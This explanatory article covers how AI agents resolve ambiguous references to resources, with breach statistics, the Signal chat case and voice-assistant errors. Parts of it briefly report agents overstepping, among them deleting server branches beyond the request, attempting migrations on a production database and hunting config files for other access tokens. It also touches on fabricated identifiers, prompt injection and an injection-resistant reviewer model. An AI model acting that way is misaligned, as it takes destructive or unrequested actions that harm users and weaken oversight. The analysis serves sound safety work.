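# Resolving ambiguous natural-language references to resources by AI agents

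## What it means to resolve a reference, and how it goes wrong without an attack

An AI agent is a program in which a language model operates other software on a person's behalf, for example to send mail, edit files or change database records. People instruct agents in ordinary language, which refers to things loosely. "John", "the old branch" and "my job" are references, the words a user chooses to point to something. A resource is anything the agent can act on. To act on a resource, software needs an identifier, a value that specifies exactly one resource in a system, such as an email address, an account number or a file path. Resolution is the step that turns the reference into the identifier. An agent that gets this step wrong can write a good email and send it to the wrong person, even though it has full permission and no attacker is involved.

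Computer scientists worked on versions of this problem long before agents existed. Entity linking matches a name in a text to an entry in a knowledge base, and entity resolution finds records in messy databases that describe the same thing. Babu and Indukuri (2026), in *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, point out that an agent, by contrast, makes the match in the middle of a task, so a wrong match can take effect at once and may be impossible to undo. They add that the agent also has to decide whether to act or ask first.

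### From the words to the tool call

A user has a contract open and types "send it to John". The user means John Marsh in the finance department, but the address book also lists John Abara at a client's office and John Teller, who services the user's boiler.

A language model produces only text, and it reaches other software through tools, which are functions that developers have described to it. In the cycle that Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) describe in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, the model sees the tool definitions and writes a structured call that names a tool and fills in its fields. The host, the program that runs the model, executes the call, and the result can shape the model's next step. The paper counts both reads and writes as tool calls, so searching an address book is a tool call, just as sending a message is.

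The request therefore takes at least two calls. The first is a lookup, a read-only search of the address book for "John". It returns candidates, which are resources the reference could mean given what the agent knows so far. Suppose it returns all three. The agent looks for something to tell them apart, such as whether the contract concerns a budget or whether the user wrote to Marsh that morning. It picks one entry and copies that entry's address into the recipient field of the second call, which goes to the mail tool. The mail tool doesn't use the word "John" and delivers to whichever address it receives, whether Abara's or Marsh's.

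"It" is also a reference, and the agent has to resolve it to one file. The message goes wrong if the agent resolves either reference incorrectly. If an agent resolves each one correctly 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets both right only about 90% of the time.

Babu and Indukuri write C(m, S) for the set of candidates that remain plausible for a mention m (their term for a reference) when the environment is in state S. They call the mention ambiguous when that set has more than one member, |C(m, S)| > 1. Ambiguity therefore depends on the state of the environment as well as the user's words. "John" is clear in an address book with one John and becomes ambiguous when the user saves a second, even though the user's habits of speech have not changed.

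### Designation and authority

Which resource the user means (designation) is a separate question from whether the agent may act on it (authority). Most software security deals with authority. Surapani and colleagues divide it into authentication (establishing who is making a request) and authorization (determining whether the rules allow that request). For the contract, authentication confirms that the agent works for this user, and authorization confirms that this user may send mail to this address. Both checks pass for Marsh, Abara and Teller, so they can't show which one the user meant.

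Tighter permissions help a little. An employer could bar the work account from writing to the boiler man, which leaves two Johns, Marsh and Abara. But the user has good reason to write to both, and permissions that allow this can't stop the agent from sending one of them a contract meant for the other.

Security engineers call a related failure the confused deputy problem. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. The compiler had permission to write files in its home directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it. The compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission and the user's request, and had no way to specify which one it was using. Miller, Yee and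 Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, use the term ambient authority for authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". When a program with ambient authority tries to open a file, the operating system grants or refuses the request based on everything the program is allowed to do, regardless of the request's purpose.

The three Johns are a different case. Under the formal definition in *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026), a confused deputy has a privilege that the user lacks and exercises it because of the user's request. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee who is not allowed to open the personnel database and asks an agent that can open it to show everyone's salaries. The agent should have acted with the employee's permissions and refused. Acting with the user's permissions would not help the agent choose which John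 should get the contract, because the user is allowed to write to all three.

Part of Hardy's analysis carries over. He saw it as a sign of poor design that one mechanism specified which file the compiler should write to while another authorized the writing. His solution was the capability, a single token that both identifies a resource and grants access to it. If the user picks John Marsh from a contact list and the mail program gives the agent a capability for Marsh's address alone, the agent cannot write to Abara by mistake. But in that case the user has already resolved the reference. An agent given the word "John" and capabilities for all three addresses still has to choose among them.

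### Right tool, wrong target

When an agent acts, it chooses which tool to use and which resource to use it on. The target is the resource the action will affect, and the intended target is the one the user meant. Babu and Indukuri note that each choice can be right or wrong, which gives four possible outcomes for any action an agent executes. The example below shows these outcomes for a user who asks an agent to reschedule the launch meeting.

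| Tool | Target | What the agent does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Moves the launch meeting | Success |
| Right | Wrong | Moves a different meeting about the launch | Wrong-target action |
| Wrong | Right | Deletes the launch meeting | Wrong tool |
| Wrong | Wrong | Deletes a different meeting | Wrong tool and wrong target |

If a test checks only which tool an agent chose, an agent that moves the wrong meeting scores the same as one that moves the launch meeting. Checking the format of the call does not catch the error either, because the wrong meeting also has a valid identifier and the change goes through normally. In Babu and Indukuri's experiment, the agents never picked the wrong tool, but those made to act without asking chose the wrong target in about a quarter of runs.

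The table sorts results without regard to how the agent reached them. An agent that picks among three Johns at random will choose the right one a third of the time, and the table counts that as a success. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, set a stricter standard. In their example, a customer wants a refund for a duplicate charge. If the agent reads the details of charge C1, sees $49.99, and then refunds charge C2, the refund may be permitted and the amount may even be correct, but nothing the agent read was about C2. Their evaluation replays the log of tool calls and fails any case where the agent had not established the required facts about that particular charge before acting. It also checks the tool, the target and the other arguments, so a case with the wrong target fails even if the agent did the required research. Babu and Indukuri similarly count any action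 on a specific resource as unsafe when nothing in the environment can settle which one the request means, because the agent guessed. Only the table matters to the person whose contract goes out today, but the stricter standard is better for judging whether to trust the agent tomorrow, since an agent that guessed correctly this time may guess wrong the next.

### The kinds of failure

The most familiar failure is a collision, where two or more resources fit the same reference. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example "cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" when two travellers have that name. They use an explanation from linguistics: the request presupposes that exactly one reservation fits, and a listener accepts a presupposition unless something contradicts it. An agent can discover the second reservation only through its lookup,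 so it will miss the collision if the lookup returns only the first match. When Zhao and colleagues put a second customer with the same name and zip code ahead of the intended one in a retail test, agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. Babu and Indukuri list other sources of collisions besides people's names: versions of a document, recurring meetings, a company and its subsidiaries, near-duplicate records, and a project name that appears in several systems.

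Sometimes the agent finds one plausible match and it is the wrong one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident from an internal log in which a user told the company's coding agent to "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared cluster of computers. The agent queried the cluster, chose the job with the closest name, and tried to delete it. The job could have belonged to somebody else. A rule to ask whenever the agent sees two candidates does not cover this, because the agent may see only one. The same would happen if the user meant a John they met yesterday and hadn't yet saved his address, and their address book listed just one other John.

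An agent may also make up an identifier when nothing matches the reference. *The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026) describes an agent at a simulated factory that was asked about defects at the bonding station. The agent searched the database for a nonexistent station, "BOND-1", instead of the real identifier, S4. The search returned zero rows, so the agent reported that the bonding station had no defects, when it in fact had the highest defect rate on the line that week. Across 72 tool calls in which the model could type any text into the field, it fabricated 43% of the identifiers. That figure comes from one model, Qwen3-32B, so it is weak evidence about agents in general. The fabrication rate fell to zero when the tool accepted only identifiers from the factory's list, but an agent could still choose the wrong station from that list.

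Coding agents do something similar with files. *StateMirror* (2026) examined 9,595 tool calls that rested on false assumptions and attributed more than 85% of them to assumptions about the file system, such as whether a file exists, or about names in Python. A made-up file path often just produces an error, but the bonding station case was worse because an empty result looked like good news.

When a request refers to several things, the agent has to work out which ones are included. Another user in Anthropic's log asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a software project, and copies can exist on both the user's machine and a shared server. The agent listed the branches on the server, built a pattern to match their names, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the local ones. The request also doesn't specify how old a branch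 must be, or whether a colleague's branches count. Unlike with "John", the agent can be partly right here, but deleting even one wrong branch can destroy someone's work.

Some requests don't name their target, and the current environment supplies it. "Run the migrations" asks for changes to a database's structure but doesn't say which database. The command takes the address from a configuration file or from whatever connection is active, so a person who reads both the request and the command may not see a target in either. Anthropic's log includes an agent that attempted migrations against a production database, the live one a service depends on. Anthropic attributes this to overeagerness and doesn't explain how the agent came to be connected to that database, so the incident illustrates the stakes but doesn't establish that an unstated setting was the cause.

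Finally, the agent can resolve a reference correctly and then use the result too late. If a user asks it to "send Alex the latest launch document", it might find version 4, draft the message and wait for the user's approval. In the meantime, a colleague saves version 5. The agent now has a stale reference, an identifier that still leads to a real file but no longer to the one the user means.

### Unrequested acts and attacks

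An agent can cause harm even when it resolves a reference correctly. Anthropic gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. It may be overeager and go beyond what the user would approve. It may make an honest mistake, such as taking a shared resource for a test copy. It may follow instructions that an attacker has planted in a file, web page or tool output, which is called prompt injection. Or the model may be misaligned and pursue a goal of its own. Most wrong-target actions are honest mistakes.

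One way to tell a wrong target from an act nobody asked for is to change only the identifier and see whether that would correct the call. If the agent sent the contract to Abara instead of Marsh, putting Marsh's address in the same call would correct it. But when an agent in Anthropic's log hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens, no choice of token would have corrected that, because the user never asked for the search. The test does not identify attacks. If a web page tricks the agent into mailing the contract to a stranger, Marsh's address would correct that call too, but it is an attack because somebody other than the user chose the address.

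Some incidents can be classed as either scope escalation or reference errors. Anthropic classes the "old branches" deletion as scope escalation, reasoning that a vague request does not authorize an irreversible act. One could equally say that the agent took "old branches" to include too many branches.

The distinction matters in practice because a defence against attackers can make mistakes harder to detect. Anthropic has a second model review the riskier commands before they run, and withholds tool results from that reviewer so that text planted in them cannot influence it. As a result, when an agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the reviewer cannot determine whether the agent looked it up or invented it. Anthropic accepts this limitation to make the reviewer more resistant to injection. A reviewer meant to check the resolution itself would need the lookup results,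 including any text an attacker had planted there.

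## Weighing the harm of a wrong target: the record of misdirected messages

Every check on a target has a drawback, such as taking the user's time or exposing a reviewer to planted text, so an agent's developer has to decide which actions need one, based on how much damage a wrong target would do. Agents are too new to have much of a record of such mistakes, but people have long sent messages to the wrong person, and privacy regulators have counted thousands of cases.

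### How often people write to the wrong person

Misdirected email made up 21% of the personal data security incidents reported to Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) from October to December 2024, more than any other type, according to Osterman Research's *Misdirected communications* (2025). Beyond Encryption, an email security vendor, reports that the ICO counted 1,744 emails sent to the wrong recipient in 2023, or 16% of incidents, compared with 1,230 ransomware incidents. Ireland's regulator received 6,521 valid breach notifications in 2025, almost half of them about correspondence sent to the wrong recipient, according to Mondaq's *Spotlight On The Irish Data Protection Commission's Annual Report* (2026).

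Attacks cause most of the data breaches reported in Australia. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) received 595 notifications from July to December 2024, according to its *Notifiable data breaches report* (2025). Attackers caused 404 of these, and emails to the wrong recipient caused 71, or 12%. For the next six months, Privacy Commissioner Carly Kind attributed 193 of 532 notifications to human error in *Latest Notifiable Data Breach statistics for January to June 2025*. Emails to the wrong recipient made up 44% of those 193, according to the law firm Sparke Helmore's *OAIC's Notifiable Data Breaches statistic dashboard*. That is about 85 cases, or 16% of all notifications.

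Of the 670 data breach notifications in the second half of 2025, IDM's *Data Breach Notifications Hit Record Highs* (2026) attributes 405 to attacks and 194 to human error. The year's total of 1,205 was the highest since Australia's notification scheme began in 2018, according to OAIC's *Data breach notifications increase to all time high in 2025* (2026).

Verizon, an American telecoms company, publishes an annual report on data breaches worldwide. The 2026 edition covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries, according to ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026). Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) puts 8% of breaches under "miscellaneous errors", down from 12% in the 2025 edition and 25% in 2024. Misdelivery, Verizon's term for sending something to the wrong recipient, is one of several such errors, so it accounts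 for at most 8% of all breaches. A rise in attacks would also shrink the share due to errors, so the decline doesn't show that people have become more careful. Healthcare is an exception. Becker's Hospital Review's *Staff mistakes plague healthcare cybersecurity* counts 1,438 healthcare breaches between November 2024 and October 2025 and lists misdelivery first among the most common errors.

### Why "leading cause" is misleading

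Misdirected email is the most common type of incident in the ICO's figures, but it is well behind attacks in Australia's and Verizon's. Reporting rules explain some of the difference. Guernsey requires organisations to report every personal data breach, and misdirected email was the most common type there in early 2026, according to *Encouraging signs in latest personal data breach statistics* (2026) by ODPA, the Guernsey regulator. Most reports there concern fairly minor mistakes. ODPA classed only 12 of 61 breaches as high-risk in *Improved breach reporting by employees in final quarter of 2025*. British organisations have to notify the ICO only if a breach is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. A misdirected email about a printer toner order would not meet that test, according to LegalVision, a legal services firm. Australia's national scheme covers only breaches likely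 to cause serious harm, which excludes many misdirected emails.

The share of breaches attributed to human error also varies with who has to report. In New South Wales, public bodies filed 87 notifications between July and December 2025. IPC NSW's *MNDB Scheme Data Snapshot* (2026) attributes 87% of the state government's breaches and 95% of local government's to human error. Across the national scheme, which also covers private businesses, the share for the same six months was 29%.

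Misdirected email can also top a list because of how regulators divide the categories. In the ICO's 2023 figures, ransomware and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or opening malicious files) were separate categories. Each had fewer reports than the 1,744 for misdirected email, but together they had 2,162.

Counting cases also gives an email about one customer the same weight as the theft of an entire customer database. The OAIC's figures for July to December 2024, below, show how much this matters. The last column multiplies the average by the number of cases.

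| Cause | Notifications | Median people affected | Average people affected | Approximate total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email to wrong recipient | 71 | 1 | 17 | 1,200 |
| Failure to use blind copy | 13 | 47 | 244 | 3,200 |
| Phishing | 84 | 77 | 1,220 | 102,000 |
| Ransomware | 60 | 819 | 26,878 | 1.6 million |

Wrong-recipient emails outnumbered ransomware attacks, but ransomware affected more than a thousand times as many people. The gap may be growing. OAIC (2026) reported in October that large-scale breaches were still increasing. *Mega breaches nearly triple as health sector tops Australia's data breach count* (San Jose, 2026) reports that the number of breaches affecting over a million people rose from 4 to 11.

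The number of people affected doesn't measure how badly each one suffers. The Australian scheme covers only breaches likely to cause serious harm, so even a case affecting one person met that standard. In one Irish case, very few people saw a misdirected complaint, but they were the people its sender had most reason to worry about. A sports club's child safety officer received the complaint, an email about one of the club's coaches. The email was then forwarded to a coach by mistake, and someone read it aloud at a meeting of several coaches and revealed who had sent it.

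None of these figures gives the chance that any one email will be misdirected, because regulators don't know how many emails people send. *Case study email errors*, from OVIC, the privacy regulator in the Australian state of Victoria, is a rare exception. It describes a large Victorian government organisation that sends over 1.2 million emails a year. In 2024–25 the organisation reported sending 32 emails to the wrong address or recipient, or about one in 37,500, and another 13 with the wrong attachment. The true rate must be higher, since the organisation could report only the mistakes that somebody noticed. Attaching the wrong file is also a wrong-target error, like misreading "it" in "send it to John".

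### How address books choose the recipient

Most people address an email by typing a few letters, such as "jo", and picking from the stored addresses that match. An address-book tool returns candidates to an agent in much the same way. Osterman Research blames misdirected emails partly on this type-ahead feature and partly on the pace of office work. If the list has two similar names, a hurried sender can easily pick the wrong one.

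Reply-all also resolves a reference. A user who wants to answer "them" may mean the two colleagues who have been talking, but the button selects everyone on the thread, including a client copied in a week ago. The recipients are even harder to see with a group address. Somebody else maintains the list behind it, so the sender can choose the intended address and still not know who will read the message.

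TianPan.co's *The Reply-All That Wasn't* opens with a story about an agent that a user asks to "let Karen know we're done". The contact lookup returns the address of Karen's team, and an internal update mentioning a customer's renewal risk reaches forty inboxes, including that customer's. The article names no company and cites no source for the story, so it is best read as an illustration. The article also suggests, plausibly but without measurements, that agents may favour group addresses because these are short and people search for them often. Its point about tools is still sound. A mail tool has the same recipient field for one person and for forty, and an agent can't tell them apart unless the lookup returns that information.

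A sender can also choose the right contact but have the wrong address stored for it. The OAIC's definition of a wrong-recipient email covers both a misaddressed message and "having a wrong address on file". These errors need different remedies, because showing the user two contacts named John helps them choose the right one but doesn't help if John Marsh's entry contains somebody else's address.

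Forgetting to use blind copy (BCC) is a separate mistake, in which someone emails a group with all the addresses in the "To" field, so every recipient can see the others. If a clinic sent a notice to its HIV patients this way, each message would go to an intended recipient, but the clinic would still have disclosed who its patients were. Changing an identifier would not fix this, and an agent that checked each recipient against the user's request would find nothing wrong. The ICO counts these cases separately. Egress, another email security vendor, puts them at 3% of reports over three years, compared with 18% for emails to the wrong recipient.

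### The Signal group chat of March 2025

The best-known case of a wrong recipient occurred in March 2025, when Mike Waltz, then the US national security adviser, set up a group chat on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, where senior officials discussed air strikes on the Houthis in Yemen. Using a stored number, he mistakenly added Jeffrey Goldberg, the editor of *The Atlantic*, who could read the messages, including the planned timing of the strikes.

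Hugo Lowell's April 2025 report in the *Guardian* gives the most detailed explanation, based on unnamed people familiar with an internal White House investigation. In October 2024 Goldberg emailed Donald Trump's presidential campaign about a story he was preparing. The email reached Brian Hughes, a campaign spokesman, who pasted its text, including Goldberg's signature and phone number, into a message to Waltz. Because Hughes had sent the message, Waltz's iPhone associated the number with him, and it was saved to Hughes's contact card through a feature that suggests contact updates. About five months later, Waltz tried to add Hughes, by then a spokesman for the National Security Council, and added Goldberg instead.

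Lowell's account warrants some caution because it came from people inside an administration that wanted an innocent explanation, and because Goldberg had already publicly dismissed the idea that a number could end up in somebody's phone by accident. But the account gives a specific sequence of steps by which that could have happened.

If that account is right, a careful sender would have seen nothing wrong. Waltz looked for Hughes and found an entry with Hughes's name on it. Rechecking the name would only have made him more confident. He could have caught the error by checking the number against an independent source, such as a staff directory, but few people do that for a colleague already in their contacts.

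An agent told to "add Brian to the group" would have been in the same position, because its lookup would have returned one Brian Hughes and given it no reason to ask. Even if the agent had shown Waltz the name and asked for approval, he would probably have given it. The harm also depended heavily on the content of the messages. If the group had been planning an office lunch, the same mistake would have been a minor embarrassment.

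### The thin record of agents

There are few public cases of AI agents writing to the wrong person. OpenAI has disclosed that its agent Operator sent an email to the wrong recipient, but most evidence on agents comes from tests.

The official statistics are unlikely to fill this gap soon, because they don't separate agents from people. The OAIC defines human error as an unintended action by an individual, and a system fault as a process error "not caused by direct human error". If an employee asks an agent to email Alex and it picks the wrong Alex, the employer could reasonably report the mistake as either, and the OAIC's glossary has no category for agents. The lack of public cases is therefore weak evidence that agents rarely make this mistake.

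It would also be wrong to compare Victoria's figure of one in 37,500 emails with the quarter of runs that went wrong when Babu and Indukuri made agents act without asking. Most of their tasks deliberately included candidates that were easy to confuse, while the Victorian figure covers a year of ordinary mail, much of which was presumably unambiguous. A fair comparison would give people and agents the same requests and address book.

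### Ranking actions by the cost of a wrong target

Babu and Indukuri sort actions into four risk levels. Reading and retrieving are low risk, since an agent that picks the wrong target only opens the wrong document or ticket. Drafting is medium risk. Sending, sharing and updating are high risk, because a message could reach the wrong person or an edit could change the wrong record. Deleting, cancelling and closing are critical.

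They use these levels to weight errors. A wrong-target action scores r(t), the risk weight of the tool t, and any other outcome scores zero. The average score over all runs reflects both how often wrong-target actions occur and how harmful they are. For example, when a filter showed the agent only tools related to the request, its rate of wrong-target actions fell from 26.0% to 24.0%, and the weighted score fell from 1.123 to 1.037. Both are drops of about 8%, so the filter did not reduce serious errors more than minor ones.

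The levels are a reasonable starting point because a developer can assign them before the agent runs, knowing only which tools it has. But the weight depends on the tool and not on the target or the content, so an email about toner to the wrong colleague gets the same weight as war plans sent to a journalist. The order is also debatable. The scale rates closing a support ticket as critical and sending an email as only high, even though anyone can reopen a ticket and a sender can't take back what a stranger has already read.

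Three properties help separate such cases: reversibility (whether someone can restore the earlier state), reach (how many people the mistake affects) and privacy (what the wrong person could learn). The table below applies them to ten ordinary actions, assuming typical office content, and orders the actions roughly from least to most harmful. The ratings and the order are judgements. The last column gives each type of action's level in Babu and Indukuri's scheme.

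| Action on the wrong target | Reversibility | Reach | Privacy | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open one of the user's own documents | Nothing to reverse | User | None | Low |
| Draft a reply in an email thread | Delete the draft | User | None until sent | Medium |
| Close a support ticket | Reopen it | One customer | Slight | Critical |
| Move a meeting | Move it back, with apologies | Attendees | Slight | High |
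| Update a customer's address | Easy once someone notices | One customer | Later mail may go astray | High |
| Cancel a flight booking | The fare or seat may be gone | One traveller | Slight | Critical |
| Share a folder with a colleague | Can end access, but not recover copies | One person | Depends on the files | High |
| Email a contract to an outsider | Very hard | One recipient | Serious | High |
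| Delete a shared database | Needs a good backup | Everyone who relies on it | Slight | Critical |
| Send a personnel file to a group address | Very hard | Everyone on the list | Severe | High |

The order would change with the details. Losing a database that was backed up an hour ago is less serious than sending a contract to a competitor, and a cancelled flight matters more if the traveller is going to a funeral. But the table shows why a single rule for all "send" actions would be too strict for some messages and too lax for others. A developer could raise the level when a message goes outside the company, has an attachment or uses a group address. Software can detect all of these without understanding the message.

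The low rating for reading also needs a qualification, because an agent that opens the wrong file may use what it finds in its next step, whereas a person usually notices the mistake and closes the file. If a customer asks about a bill and the agent opens another customer's account, the read changes nothing in the database. But it leads to harm if the agent puts the other customer's details in its reply, even though the reply goes to the right person.

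## Checking what was said: voice assistants

Unlike a typed request, a spoken one has to pass through speech recognition, which can change the user's words before they reach the agent. If the user says "John" and the agent receives "Joan", even a perfect search of the address book will find the wrong person.

### From the wake word to the call

Voice assistants have traditionally handled a request such as "call John Marsh" in five stages. The device starts recording when it detects its wake word, such as "Alexa". A speech recogniser transcribes what follows. The assistant then works out the intent, meaning the kind of action the user wants and the part each name plays in it. Next it looks for a match in the user's contacts or, for an order, in a product catalogue. Finally, it may ask the user to confirm.

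| Stage | Example of an error | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Wake word | A word in a conversation sounds like "Alexa" | The assistant treats the conversation as a request |
| Transcription | "John Marsh" becomes "Joan Marsh" | The assistant searches for Joan |
| Intent | In "tell John that Joan is late", the assistant takes Joan as the recipient | Joan gets the message |
| Match | The contacts include no Joan Marsh, but they do include Joan Marshall | The assistant chooses Joan Marshall |
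| Confirmation | Somebody else in the room says "right" | The assistant goes ahead |

Any of these mistakes can occur without an error message. "Joan Marsh" is a valid name, so the contact search cannot detect that the user said something else. If the recogniser passes on only its best guess, the later stages also have no record that "John" was a close second.

Some newer systems use a single speech-to-speech model, which takes in audio and produces audio directly, instead of a cascade of separate models that transcribe, reason and speak. *EVA-Bench* (2026) tests voice agents of both kinds. A speech-to-speech model can still confuse John with Joan, and it may leave no transcript in which a developer could spot the mistake.

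The right match also depends on who is speaking. Google's speakers can tell members of a household apart with a feature called Voice Match. Google warns that if nobody sets it up, anyone can use the owner's contacts, as long as the owner has turned on personal results. A guest who says "call Mum" could then reach the owner's mother, even though the device transcribed both words correctly.

### The Portland case

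An Amazon Echo, a speaker that runs the Alexa assistant, recorded a private conversation between a woman in Portland, Oregon, and her husband, and sent it to one of his employees in Seattle. The employee called her in May 2018 and told her to unplug her Alexa devices immediately, according to Pullen (2018), in *Amazon Explains Why Woman's Amazon Alexa Device Randomly Recorded*. WHYY's *Amazon Echo recorded and sent couple's conversation* reports that the couple had been talking about hardwood floors.

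Amazon's explanation, quoted in CBS News' *Amazon*, is that the device misheard a conversation four times in a row. A word that sounded like "Alexa" woke the device. It interpreted the talk that followed as a request to send a message. It asked aloud, "To whom?", and matched background talk to a name in the contacts. It then asked whether that contact was right, and interpreted more background talk as "right".

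The device asked who should get the message and read the name back before sending it. The couple answered neither question, but the software treated their conversation as the answers. The questions added little protection because they relied on the same microphone and recogniser that had already misheard the conversation twice. An Echo also signals with a light or a sound when it detects its wake word, according to Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*, but that helps only if someone notices. WHYY reports that the couple didn't know the device was recording.

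Amazon called the chain of events unlikely, which is plausible, though the company had an obvious interest in saying so. But an event with a one in ten million chance of happening to a given device in a given week will still happen about once a week across ten million devices.

Nobody wanted to send the recording to anyone, so this was not strictly a wrong-target action. But a device that can find a contact's name in a conversation about flooring can also find the wrong name in a genuine request.

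### Why names are hard to recognise

A speech recogniser weighs how well each word fits the sound against how likely the word is in that sentence. It rates rare surnames such as "Abara" as unlikely because its training data contains few examples of them. The rest of the sentence doesn't help much, since almost any name could follow "call", whereas only a few words make sense after "turn off the". Accents also change the sounds, and some names, such as Jon and John, sound identical.

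Word error rate (WER), the usual measure of a recogniser's accuracy, hides these errors because it gives a wrong name the same weight as a wrong "the". WER is (S + D + I) / N, where S, D and I are the numbers of words the recogniser substituted, deleted and inserted, and N is the number of words the speaker said.

*Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) tested dictation systems on scripts that mention people, products and apps. Across all the English recordings, every system got names right less often than other words. Deepgram, a commercial recogniser run without its custom-vocabulary option, had the largest gap, at 9.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 16.7). Only 183 of the 10,776 words were names, so the gap added about 0.2 points to Deepgram's word error rate. A system that got every name wrong and every other word right would have a word error rate of 1.7%.

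Noise seems to explain much of the difference between names and other words. Many of the errors came from messages that speakers whispered or recorded with a fan running. In the quiet English recordings, no system had a clear gap between names and other words, although those recordings included only 123 name words. Even in the full set, only Deepgram's gap remained clear after a correction for 13 comparisons.

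Accent has a larger effect in the other recent measurements. Husain, Pandey and Singh (2026), in *Beyond WER*, studied the conversational English of speakers from India, Indonesia and Latin America. Tuning a model for each region raised the share of names and other entities captured in transcripts from 53–55% to 80–85%. All three researchers work for the company Stimuler and were testing their own system.

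*Mind the Accent Gap* (2026) tested a voice assistant that answered questions about personal spending, using speakers with British accents, and traced errors through to the tool call. Even with clean audio, 21.9% of the tool calls were wrong. The speakers grouped as "Other British", who had several regional accents, got the worst results from every model in most conditions. One of them asked how much they had spent at Tesco last year, and the recogniser produced "Hi Monte Santesco last year". The assistant took no action, which was unhelpful but safe. An assistant that chose the merchant with the closest name might have given the total for a different shop without expressing any doubt.

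The same study shows that a high WER can also make a system look more dangerous than it is. With overlapping speech in the background, one recogniser had a WER of 49.8%, but 67% of its requests still led to exactly the right tool call. Most of its errors were extra filler words, and it usually transcribed the important financial terms correctly.

A list of likely names can help. In *OSynth* (2026), a test of meeting transcription, the three most common kinds of error, including name confusions, made up about two thirds of the differences between the transcripts and what people had said. In one transcript, the system assigned a task to a name it had made up. When it could identify speakers from voice samples, it correctly assigned the task to Darren Okafor.

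A contact list can serve the same purpose. If Abara is on the list, the recogniser is more likely to transcribe that name correctly. But it also becomes more likely to produce any name on the list, even when the user says the name of someone who isn't on it. That could be how talk about floors was matched to the name of an employee in Seattle, although Amazon didn't explain the match in its statement.

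### How small errors add up

The following probabilities are invented. Suppose a user asks to call John Marsh 1,000 times. The device wakes 98% of the time, transcribes the name correctly 95% of the time, gets the intent right 99% of the time and finds the right contact 97% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that a call reaches Marsh is

0.98 × 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.97 ≈ 0.894.

About 106 of the 1,000 requests fail, even though no stage fails more than 5% of the time. In 20 of them the device doesn't wake, and the user repeats the request. If half of the other 86 end with a message such as "I couldn't find that contact", and in the other half the assistant chooses somebody else, it makes 43 wrong calls.

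If the assistant first asks "Call Joan Marshall?" and this catches 90% of those errors, about four wrong calls remain. But the 90% figure holds only if the question works as well after a mistake as at other times. In a noisy car, the noise that made the assistant hear "John" as "Joan" can also keep the driver from hearing the question or make the assistant hear "no" as "yes". The question caught nothing in Portland. If it catches only half of the errors in this example, about 21 wrong calls remain.

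### Explicit, implicit and on-screen confirmation

A voice assistant uses explicit confirmation when it asks "Call John Smith, mobile?" and waits for an answer. It uses implicit confirmation, which is quicker, when it announces "Calling John Smith" and goes ahead unless the user interrupts. The difference matters most when the user isn't listening, because silence stops the action only under explicit confirmation. With implicit confirmation, the Portland recording would have been sent after three mishearings instead of four.

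Siri, Apple's assistant, has used both explicit and implicit confirmation. According to MacRumors, Siri used to read each message back and ask for approval, until iOS 16 let users turn this step off. *"Hey Siri text person I am on the way" not working* (2024), a post on Apple's forum, complains that Siri had stopped saying "Sending to (person)" and now asked whether to change the message or send it. The new question is explicit but, as the post describes it, leaves out the recipient's name, so it would do less to catch a wrong contact than the old announcement. In *How to disable siri from repeating a text message to be sent* (2024), another user gives an implicit version that includes the recipient, in which Siri says "sending to mom" and then the text.

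A screen can show what speech leaves out, such as whether the assistant chose Jon or John and which number it will dial. But drivers shouldn't be reading a screen, and blind users can't. *Turn off automatic send* (mads158, 2024) describes the writer's visually impaired friend, whose iPhone had begun sending messages automatically. Siri sometimes misheard her, and she could no longer correct the text before it was sent.

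Catching an error is also easier than fixing it. *τ-Elicitation* (2026) tested how well voice agents collect details from callers. OpenAI's GPT got 69% of the details wrong at first, Google's Gemini 65% and xAI's Grok 42%. The agents could read a detail back or ask the caller to spell it. Of 347 details that were wrong at first, this is how many ended up correct:

| What the agent did | Corrected |
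|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| Read-back only | 26% |
| Spelling only | 24% |
| Both | 35% |

The agents decided when to check, so the differences may partly reflect which details they chose to check. Most of the errors remained even when an agent used both methods, probably because a caller who answers "no" and repeats the name gives the recogniser the same sounds in the same voice. None of the systems checked more often with the caller voice it understood worst.

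The read-back can introduce new errors. Voice agents in *EVA-Bench* changed letters, dropped digits and added sounds when they spoke names and codes. A user could therefore reject the right target or approve a wrong one that sounded right.

### How the rebuilt assistants confirm

Amazon, Apple and Google have rebuilt their assistants on large language models. Amazon's new version is Alexa+. According to Amazon's *Using Email to Contacts with Alexa+*, the user sends an email by naming a contact, dictating the message, reviewing the draft and confirming it. According to Amazon's *How to Book Local Services with Alexa+*, the assistant also confirms the details before it books a local service, and it needs the user's agreement to cancel a booking that carries a fee.

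Amazon's *About Ticketing with Alexa+* describes two confirmations in a ticket purchase. The user confirms the details first, and Alexa gives a spoken confirmation once the booking is complete. The spoken confirmation serves as a receipt, so it can reveal that Alexa booked the wrong show but can't prevent it.

Owners can require a four-digit code for voice purchases, according to Tom's Guide's *How Alexa+ accidentally ruined my kid's birthday*. The code stops a child who doesn't know it from buying a toy, but a parent can still enter it for the wrong product.

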